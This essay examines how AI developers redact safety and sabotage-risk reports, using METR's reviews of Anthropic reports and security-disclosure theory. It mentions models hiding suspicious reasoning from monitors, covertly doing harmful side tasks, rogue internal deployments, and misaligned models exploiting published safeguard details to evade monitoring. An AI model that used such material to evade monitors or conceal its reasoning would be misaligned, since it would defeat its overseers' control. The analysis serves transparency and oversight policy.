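METR next reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, from which Anthropic had removed five passages. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. Each redaction had a footnote.

METR questioned two of the labels. It said one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It would also have added "operational security" as a reason for the public-safety redaction, which suggests that the passage was partly about protecting Anthropic's own operations. These corrections are small, but they show that a reader who can't see a passage can learn little from its label.

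On the main point METR again sided with Anthropic, concluding that publishing any of the five passages would do the company some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it said that some information from one passage could be released with little harm. A FOIA judge would treat that as a question of segregability and could order the release, while METR could only mention it.

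The review also includes a figure that a cautious developer might redact. METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%. Anthropic checked the review for sensitive information before publication and left that figure in.

### What no redaction mark covers

A redaction mark shows that someone removed a passage from the report, but no mark appears where the company never wrote the information down or never included it. Some of METR's most useful discoveries were of information missing in this way.

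While reviewing the 2025 report, METR asked whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4 in ways that might distort its written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and a model penalised for suspicious thoughts may learn to hide them. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Studying the redactions could not have revealed this, because Anthropic didn't know it at first.

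The Opus 4.6 review has similar examples. Anthropic scanned its training environments for anything that might reward a model for seeking power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. It also told METR about flaws in its experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task, and thought the model was probably worse at this than the report indicated. METR didn't assess whether the report should have included such private information.

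The clearest case is Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which had no redactions for METR to judge. Anthropic argued in it that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey in which 16 employees estimated how likely it was that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so the survey couldn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance.

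Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which Anthropic had acknowledged in private. METR called the published summary inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and the model's record since release. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

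The number of redactions is a poor measure of how much a report withholds, because a report can also omit information without marking a redaction. Anthropic's definition of "significantly redacted" has the same weakness, since it covers only what the redactions remove. Anthropic's policy partly makes up for this by requiring a report to cover every consideration material to the risk analysis. But nobody outside the company can tell whether a report has done so until an outsider asks questions.

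### How freely METR could write

METR's favourable opinion of the redactions carries weight only to the extent that METR was free to criticise them. METR did all its reviews of Anthropic's reports under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic read the reviews before publication. In 2025 the company made no changes. For both reviews in 2026 it could also veto publication, a power METR hopes to exclude from future agreements. METR's review of OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss also needed OpenAI's approval.

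Anthropic doesn't seem to have abused its veto, since it let METR publish the criticism of the employee survey. But a veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it. Readers also can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked, although Anthropic did let METR disclose that the 2026 reviews were under way.

METR tried a more independent arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts could appear in a joint public report, but the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

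The result, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), appeared in May. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning that they would run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. It also described the limits of its own independence with unusual candour:

- A company could leave without any public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information.
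- METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and the report doesn't mark where they were.
- METR had "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions, partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor especially relevant.

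METR stands by its conclusions and states that, apart from the cases it noted, no redacted information was important to those conclusions. That is reassuring about the conclusions, but readers still can't tell how many details are missing or whether they would all have supported the same conclusions. In this respect, the joint report is less transparent than Anthropic's own reports, which mark every redaction.

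The admission about the high bar concerns the joint report, but METR's reason for it applies to any company whose cooperation METR needs. When METR calls a redaction reasonable, it may mean that the redaction is clearly justified or only that it isn't worth disputing. Its reviews of Anthropic include some small objections, which suggests it was looking for problems. The reviews are better evidence that nothing crucial is missing than that every redaction was necessary.

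### The reasons on record

The table compares the grounds for redaction in the American laws and Anthropic's policy with the reasons Anthropic gave in the two sabotage reports.

| Ground | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Anthropic's policy | Opus 4 report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets and commercial information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Four redactions |
| Public safety, including misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | One redaction |
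| The developer's cybersecurity | Yes | Not listed separately | No | No |
| National security | Yes | Only as a legal restriction | No | No |
| Compliance with the law | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Personal privacy | Not listed separately | Yes | No | No |
| Combination with other facts | No | No | No | No |

None of these texts explicitly mentions the mosaic argument, whereas the executive order on classification has a section on compilations that sets out what officials must show. The AI rules refer to trade secrets, safety, security, law and privacy, but don't specify whether a passage must be harmful on its own to be withheld or can be withheld because it would be harmful in combination with other information. Most of the redactions that METR described in detail have little to do with the mosaic argument. Four of the five in the Opus 4.6 report protected Anthropic's commercial interests,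 and a training method can be valuable to a competitor on its own.

METR's account of its own editing comes closest to describing a mosaic concern. METR had written a criticism that touched on how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training. During Anthropic's check before publication, METR reworded the criticism to be "less revealing" about what it had learned in private. The original wording may have let a reader infer something Anthropic had kept confidential.

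Developers could also rely on the mosaic argument without naming it. The phrases "public safety" in SB 53 and "could be exploited to cause harm" in Anthropic's policy are both broad enough to cover a fact that helps an attacker only when combined with others. Readers couldn't tell from a footnote citing public safety whether the missing passage explained how to defeat a safeguard or only said how many warnings come before a ban.

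## Whether the mosaic argument justifies those redactions

An AI developer needs the mosaic argument only to withhold facts that are harmless on their own, such as the number of warnings a user gets before a ban.

### The case for redaction

Premise 1 is easier to defend for a series of reports than for a single one. Suppose a company's spring report reveals that its monitoring system sends one conversation in 1,000 to human reviewers. Its autumn report mentions ten million conversations a day, and a recruiter writes online that the company employs 50 reviewers. Anyone can then work out that each reviewer gets 200 conversations a day, or less than two and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. None of these facts alone shows how carefully the reviewers read.

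Attackers can also combine reports from different companies. Developers use similar filters and monitors, so when one company describes a weakness it has fixed, an attacker may look for the same weakness at a competitor. The first company can't rule this out by studying its own safeguards. It is in the same position as the three offices that each published one harmless fact about the depot's lorries.

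As for premise 2, attackers adapt, so a fact that was useless to them last month may help them now. Combining facts is also cheap. AI agents could work out a Hacker News user's real name for a few dollars, and comparing every published system card would probably not cost much more.

The adversary might even be an AI model. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details of the safeguards on models that companies use internally could help misaligned models (those with goals their developers didn't intend) evade those safeguards. Such a model may have been trained on many of the published reports. It may never discover a fact it can't look up, because it has less opportunity than an outside attacker to learn by trial and error. The company might retrain it or shut it down the first time it was caught.

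An official evaluation can also show outsiders which of their theories about a system's weaknesses is right, even when the facts behind those theories are already public. For example, a developer might report poor results for one filter. The insider's remark in the Livermore bomb experiment had a similar effect.

### Swire's model

Soldiers tend to think secrecy makes them safer, while many computer-security experts think it makes systems weaker. In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to work out when each group is right. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers find a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders fix the weakness or alerts more of them to it.

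| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open Source | Information Sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public Domain | Military |

A developer that redacts a safeguard report treats it like a military plan, while the developer's critics treat it like open-source software, which programmers publish partly so that others can find mistakes. One report can contain all four kinds of fact, so the developer has to consider each fact separately.

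Swire thought disclosure does the least good where defenders can identify one another and have a chain of command to improve their defences. A company that runs a model on its own servers is close to this situation, because its engineers can repair a filter for every user at once without telling anybody. Microsoft couldn't do that with its email program Outlook, because millions of people had to install each repair themselves, and attackers would learn of the flaw when users did. The developer of a model that anyone can download has the same problem, because people who build products on the model need to know which protections it lacks.

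Some useful defenders work outside the company. Charnock and Mehta Moreno's paper describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found weaknesses, which the companies then addressed by strengthening their safeguards. But neither case required publication, because the companies knew who was doing the testing.

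Publication does more than private review to make a company act on what the experts find. Swire called this the accountability effect of openness. A private reviewer can tell a company that its monitoring is poor, but customers and legislators can pressure the company only if they know about the problem.

### The case against redaction

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the same ideas, compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives will walk round it next time and can tell others where it is. So the value of secrecy depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and whether they share what they learn.

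Anyone with an account can send a public AI model many requests, see at once which ones it refuses, and post the results. Under premise 3, withholding facts about those refusals does little, because attackers can get the same facts from the model. Serious attackers may share less than hobbyists, since a company can fix a weakness once it hears about it, but each can still learn what the model refuses by testing it alone.

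Swire contrasted the pit with a hidden camera, which a burglar can walk past every night without learning that it exists. Many AI safeguards work like the camera. A user can't tell when a monitor marks a conversation for later review, but can tell when a filter refuses a request. The security expert Adam Shostack objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. Swire agreed that it often is, and named surveillance as the one clear area where everything depends on keeping methods secret. The case for redaction is therefore much stronger for silent monitoring than for visible refusals.

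Attackers can't always test as often as they like, either. Dave Aitel (2004), who ran a security company, argued on a mailing list that an attacker can run any program as many times as an attack requires. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker doesn't have continuous access. Most leading AI models run on their developers' systems, and a developer can close an attacker's account, though the attacker may be able to open another. Aitel's argument is stronger for models that people can download, because nobody can cut off access to a copy on the attacker's own computer.

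#### Kerckhoffs's principle

The 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that an encryption system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, as BCS's *Security through obscurity* explains. RSA, a widely used encryption method, follows this principle. Its mathematics is public and experts have attacked it for decades, but each user keeps a private key. A user whose key leaks can make a new one in seconds, whereas replacing a leaked design could take years. One careless employee can therefore ruin a defence that depends on a hidden design.

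Developers can apply the principle to some AI safeguards. A company that examines a random 5% of conversations can publish both the percentage and the method, because an attacker still won't know whether a particular conversation will be examined. The random choice works like a key, and the company makes a new one every day. If the company instead examined only conversations containing certain words, publishing the list would defeat the safeguard. It would then have a reason to redact the list, but redesigning the safeguard would be better.

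Kerckhoffs was giving designers a goal, and it doesn't follow that everyone should publish a weak design. AI safeguards are still weak in important ways. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), which summarises an international report by independent experts, describes protections against misuse as improved but still fragile against sophisticated attacks. Swire noted in a footnote that if mathematicians learned to break RSA, hiding would matter more in encryption, because there would be no fundamentally strong method to rely on. Secrecy has some value to AI developers for the same reason, but a developer that relies on it should tell readers how far its conclusions depend on attackers not knowing what it withheld.

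#### Old facts

Safeguards change quickly, so a published setting may be wrong by the time anyone tries to use it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. A developer can also make a fact out of date on purpose, for example by changing an alarm threshold and then publishing the old one. Swire's defender does something similar by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks, which makes the attackers' map useless.

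This doesn't work for everything. A company can change a threshold in an afternoon, but it may keep the same cloud provider for years. Old figures can also reveal a company's habits, such as responding slowly during holidays.

#### Two motives for silence

According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separated an organisation's security motive for secrecy from its competitive motive in a later article. The two are largely independent, so a fact can be commercially valuable without helping an attacker. A company with both motives can choose to mention only the more respectable one.

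Swire argued in 2001 that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society. An AI developer has something like a monopoly on information about its own safeguards, even if it has many competitors for customers. It may also want to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to publish stress test results that make their safeguards look inadequate. These incentives weaken premise 4, because although the developer knows more than anyone else about what an attacker could do with a test result, it also gains the most from hiding a bad one.

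### Six items

These judgements apply to a typical company that runs its model on its own servers.

| Item | Harm from publishing it | Swire's category | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | Not harmful | Open Source | Publish |
| Subject areas covered | Not harmful | Public Domain | Publish |
| Detection thresholds | Harmful only in combination | Information Sharing | Summarise |
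| Response times | Harmful only in combination | Information Sharing | Summarise |
| Names of suppliers | Harmful only in combination | Military | Withhold, unless already public |
| Unrepaired weaknesses | Harmful alone | Information Sharing | Delay until repaired |

The overall failure rate is the share of harmful requests in a test that got past all the safeguards. An attacker can learn from it roughly how hard the safeguards are to beat, but not where to start, and could get a similar estimate by trying. Readers can hardly judge the safeguards without it. A breakdown by type of attack would help an attacker more, because a high failure rate for one type points to an unrepaired weakness.

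The subject areas are broad headings, such as biological weapons and computer intrusion, and a model's refusals already reveal most of them. Publishing a list of 40 narrow topics would be riskier, because an attacker could look for topics missing from it.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades similar facts by how much a company reveals when it shares them with outside evaluators. A list of safeguards counts as minimal disclosure, filter thresholds and performance figures as substantial, and direct access to the classifiers as comprehensive. This supports treating thresholds as more sensitive than a list of safeguards. It doesn't count against publishing the failure rate, because the paper's performance figures are for particular filters, and a single figure for the whole system doesn't reveal which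 filter failed.

Response times are useful to an attacker who also knows how long an attack takes. A company could report that it deals with nearly all urgent alerts within an hour, which would let readers judge whether that is fast enough. If it is short of staff for the next three weekends, it should withhold that until it has hired someone.

A supplier's name is an association because it links a company that anyone can look up to a system that an attacker wants to enter. Readers usually care more about what the supplier can access, such as whether it can copy the model's weights, and the developer can publish that without the name. If the supplier has already announced the contract in a press release, withholding the name achieves nothing. If the supplier also tests the safeguards it sold, the developer should name it, because readers need to know about the conflict of interest.

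Evidence from ordinary software gives developers a good reason to withhold details of a weakness until they have repaired it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed vulnerabilities with attacks on those disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after a vulnerability was reported. Until the repair, a developer can publish the number of known weaknesses and how serious they are.

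Some weaknesses have no foreseeable repair, so delaying disclosure until they are repaired could mean never disclosing them. In those cases, the developer should at least disclose that the weakness exists and how it affects the overall risk, while leaving out how to exploit it.

### A worked example

Detection thresholds are probably the hardest of the six to judge. Suppose a company suspends an account after a certain number of suspicious requests and is deciding whether to publish that number.

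- Each year 1,000 people try to get seriously harmful help from the model.
- Of these, 400 would read the report and have the other facts they need to make use of the threshold.
- Of those 400, 300 could find the threshold by testing, which leaves 100 who would learn it only from the report.
- Knowing the threshold would raise the chance of success for each of those 100 from 5% to 8%, so three more would succeed.
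- Each success does 10 units of harm.

Of the 1,000 people who try, only 100 matter under premises 2 and 3. The marginal harm of publishing the exact threshold is therefore 100 × 0.03 × 10 = 30 units a year.

Outside readers might notice that the threshold is too lenient and press the company to tighten it. Suppose the chance of this is 10%, and a tighter threshold would prevent 20 successes, or 200 units of harm. The expected benefit to the public of publishing the number is then 20 units, which is less than the 30 units of harm.

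The company could instead publish a range. The chance that readers get the threshold tightened would then fall only to 8%, and the attackers' chance of success would rise only from 5% to 5.5%. The company could also show the exact number only to an external reviewer, which would give a 7% chance of getting the threshold tightened and a 1% chance that the number leaks. Doing both would give an 11% chance of getting the threshold tightened.

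| What the company does | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Publishes the exact threshold | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Withholds it from everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publishes a range | 16 | 5 | +11 |
| Shows it to an external reviewer only | 14 | 0.3 | +13.7 |
| Publishes a range and shows a reviewer the exact figure | 22 | 5.3 | +16.7 |

Given these figures, the company should share the exact number with some people but not publish it. If it compared only publication and total secrecy, secrecy would look better.

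The result depends on how many attackers need the report to find the threshold. If fewer than 67 did, publishing the exact threshold would be better than total secrecy. The company could investigate this by hiring testers and counting how many find the threshold without the report.

The calculation also leaves out some benefits, such as helping customers decide whether to build on the model, and the company might leave out others. If readers find the threshold too lenient, the company gets the bad publicity while other people get most of the added safety. The company could therefore weigh the harm to itself more carefully than the benefits to the public, and sincerely conclude that secrecy is best.

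### Narrower measures

Under the keystone principle, a company would protect only the item that completes the picture. In the example of the hurried reviewers, an attacker needs the share of conversations that go to review, the total number of conversations and the number of reviewers. Withholding the number of reviewers would have been enough, but the recruiter has already revealed it, so the company must withhold one of the other two figures or accept that people can work out the answer. To know which item is still worth protecting, a company needs somebody to keep track of everything it publishes, including job advertisements.

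Delayed publication suits information that will soon stop being sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first how an internal model is related to the public ones, and telling everyone else a short time later, because early release could reveal a company's research plans. Like a mosaic claim, a delay needs a date or event that ends it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee, including at least one external expert, sign a form for each restriction, stating the threat, the likely harm, any milder alternatives, the level of disclosure and a date or condition for reconsidering. A public log would record what kind of material the committee withheld and who signed. The form covers much of what makes a mosaic claim testable, but not what other pieces an adversary already has.

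Ranges let readers judge whether a number is reasonable, but ranges from successive reports can still form a mosaic. If one report puts a threshold between 3 and 10 and the next puts it between 8 and 15, a reader who assumes it hasn't changed can infer that it is 8, 9 or 10. Using the same bands in every report prevents this. The bands must be narrow enough to be informative, since readers would learn almost nothing from a failure rate of "between 0% and 50%".

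External reviewers can read the facts that are too dangerous to publish. In their paper on evaluators, Charnock and colleagues recommend letting reviewers inspect filters and thresholds in a controlled environment, with temporary access and a record of what each person opened. They also warn that an evaluator who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. An attacker who breached such an evaluator could find the mosaic already assembled, so the evaluator's own security matters a great deal.

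Review can also improve the public part of a report. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's sabotage report. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, and Anthropic had addressed many of the earlier problems in the published report. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR couldn't publish the answers, but readers can see the questions.

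How much the public gains from a review depends on what the reviewer may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four possibilities: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary of the findings, or a detailed report. A statement that the review took place gives limited assurance, because a reviewer who found serious problems could truthfully sign it too. If an important fact would be dangerous to publish, the summary should at least state whether the reviewer agrees with the developer's conclusion and how much that agreement depends on the fact.

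### When readers need the missing fact

If a redaction is material, readers can no longer give good reasons for disagreeing. Suppose a report concludes that misuse is very unlikely because the filters rarely fail, but redacts the failure rate. A reader who would accept the conclusion at a failure rate of 1% and reject it at 20% can only decide whether to trust the company.

Critics already complain that companies ask for too much trust. Under its current policy, Anthropic aims to make a strong argument that its models are safe enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz presumed that Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is strong, and asked why anyone would ever not want external review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review for the August 2026 report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it.

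In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B−, and the other six got a D+ or lower. The *Index* also criticised company safety frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Most of these thresholds are for deciding when a model is too dangerous, and they are much safer to publish than thresholds for catching an attacker. The mosaic argument is a poor excuse for leaving them vague, because knowing when a company would add protections doesn't help anyone get past those protections.

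Company rules on redaction leave open which facts readers should get. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that it may redact or summarise disclosures "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a stricter rule for outside assessments, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It would let developers redact findings that are sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons, or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. That is a good rule, but its categories overlap for safeguards. A finding that a filter often fails is unfavourable, and the company can nearly always call it sensitive for security too. The rule would work better if the company had to publish the finding and could redact only the details an attacker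 could use.

The best argument against forcing companies to publish more is that they may avoid looking too closely for problems they would have to disclose, which has little to do with mosaics. Charnock and Mehta Moreno acknowledge this risk for disclosures about internal governance, and the same could happen with safeguards. A frank report that only a reviewer reads in full may do more for safety than a complete public report by a company that avoided looking for problems. But this is a reason to give reviewers everything, so it doesn't justify withholding a material fact from both the public and the reviewers.

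Sometimes the inference an attacker could draw is also the one the public most needs. If reviewers have less than two and a half minutes for each conversation, a researcher would want to know that as much as an attacker would, and a legislator might want to require more reviewers. A company that blacks out the number of reviewers makes the attacker's work a little harder, but it also hides that it has hired too few people.
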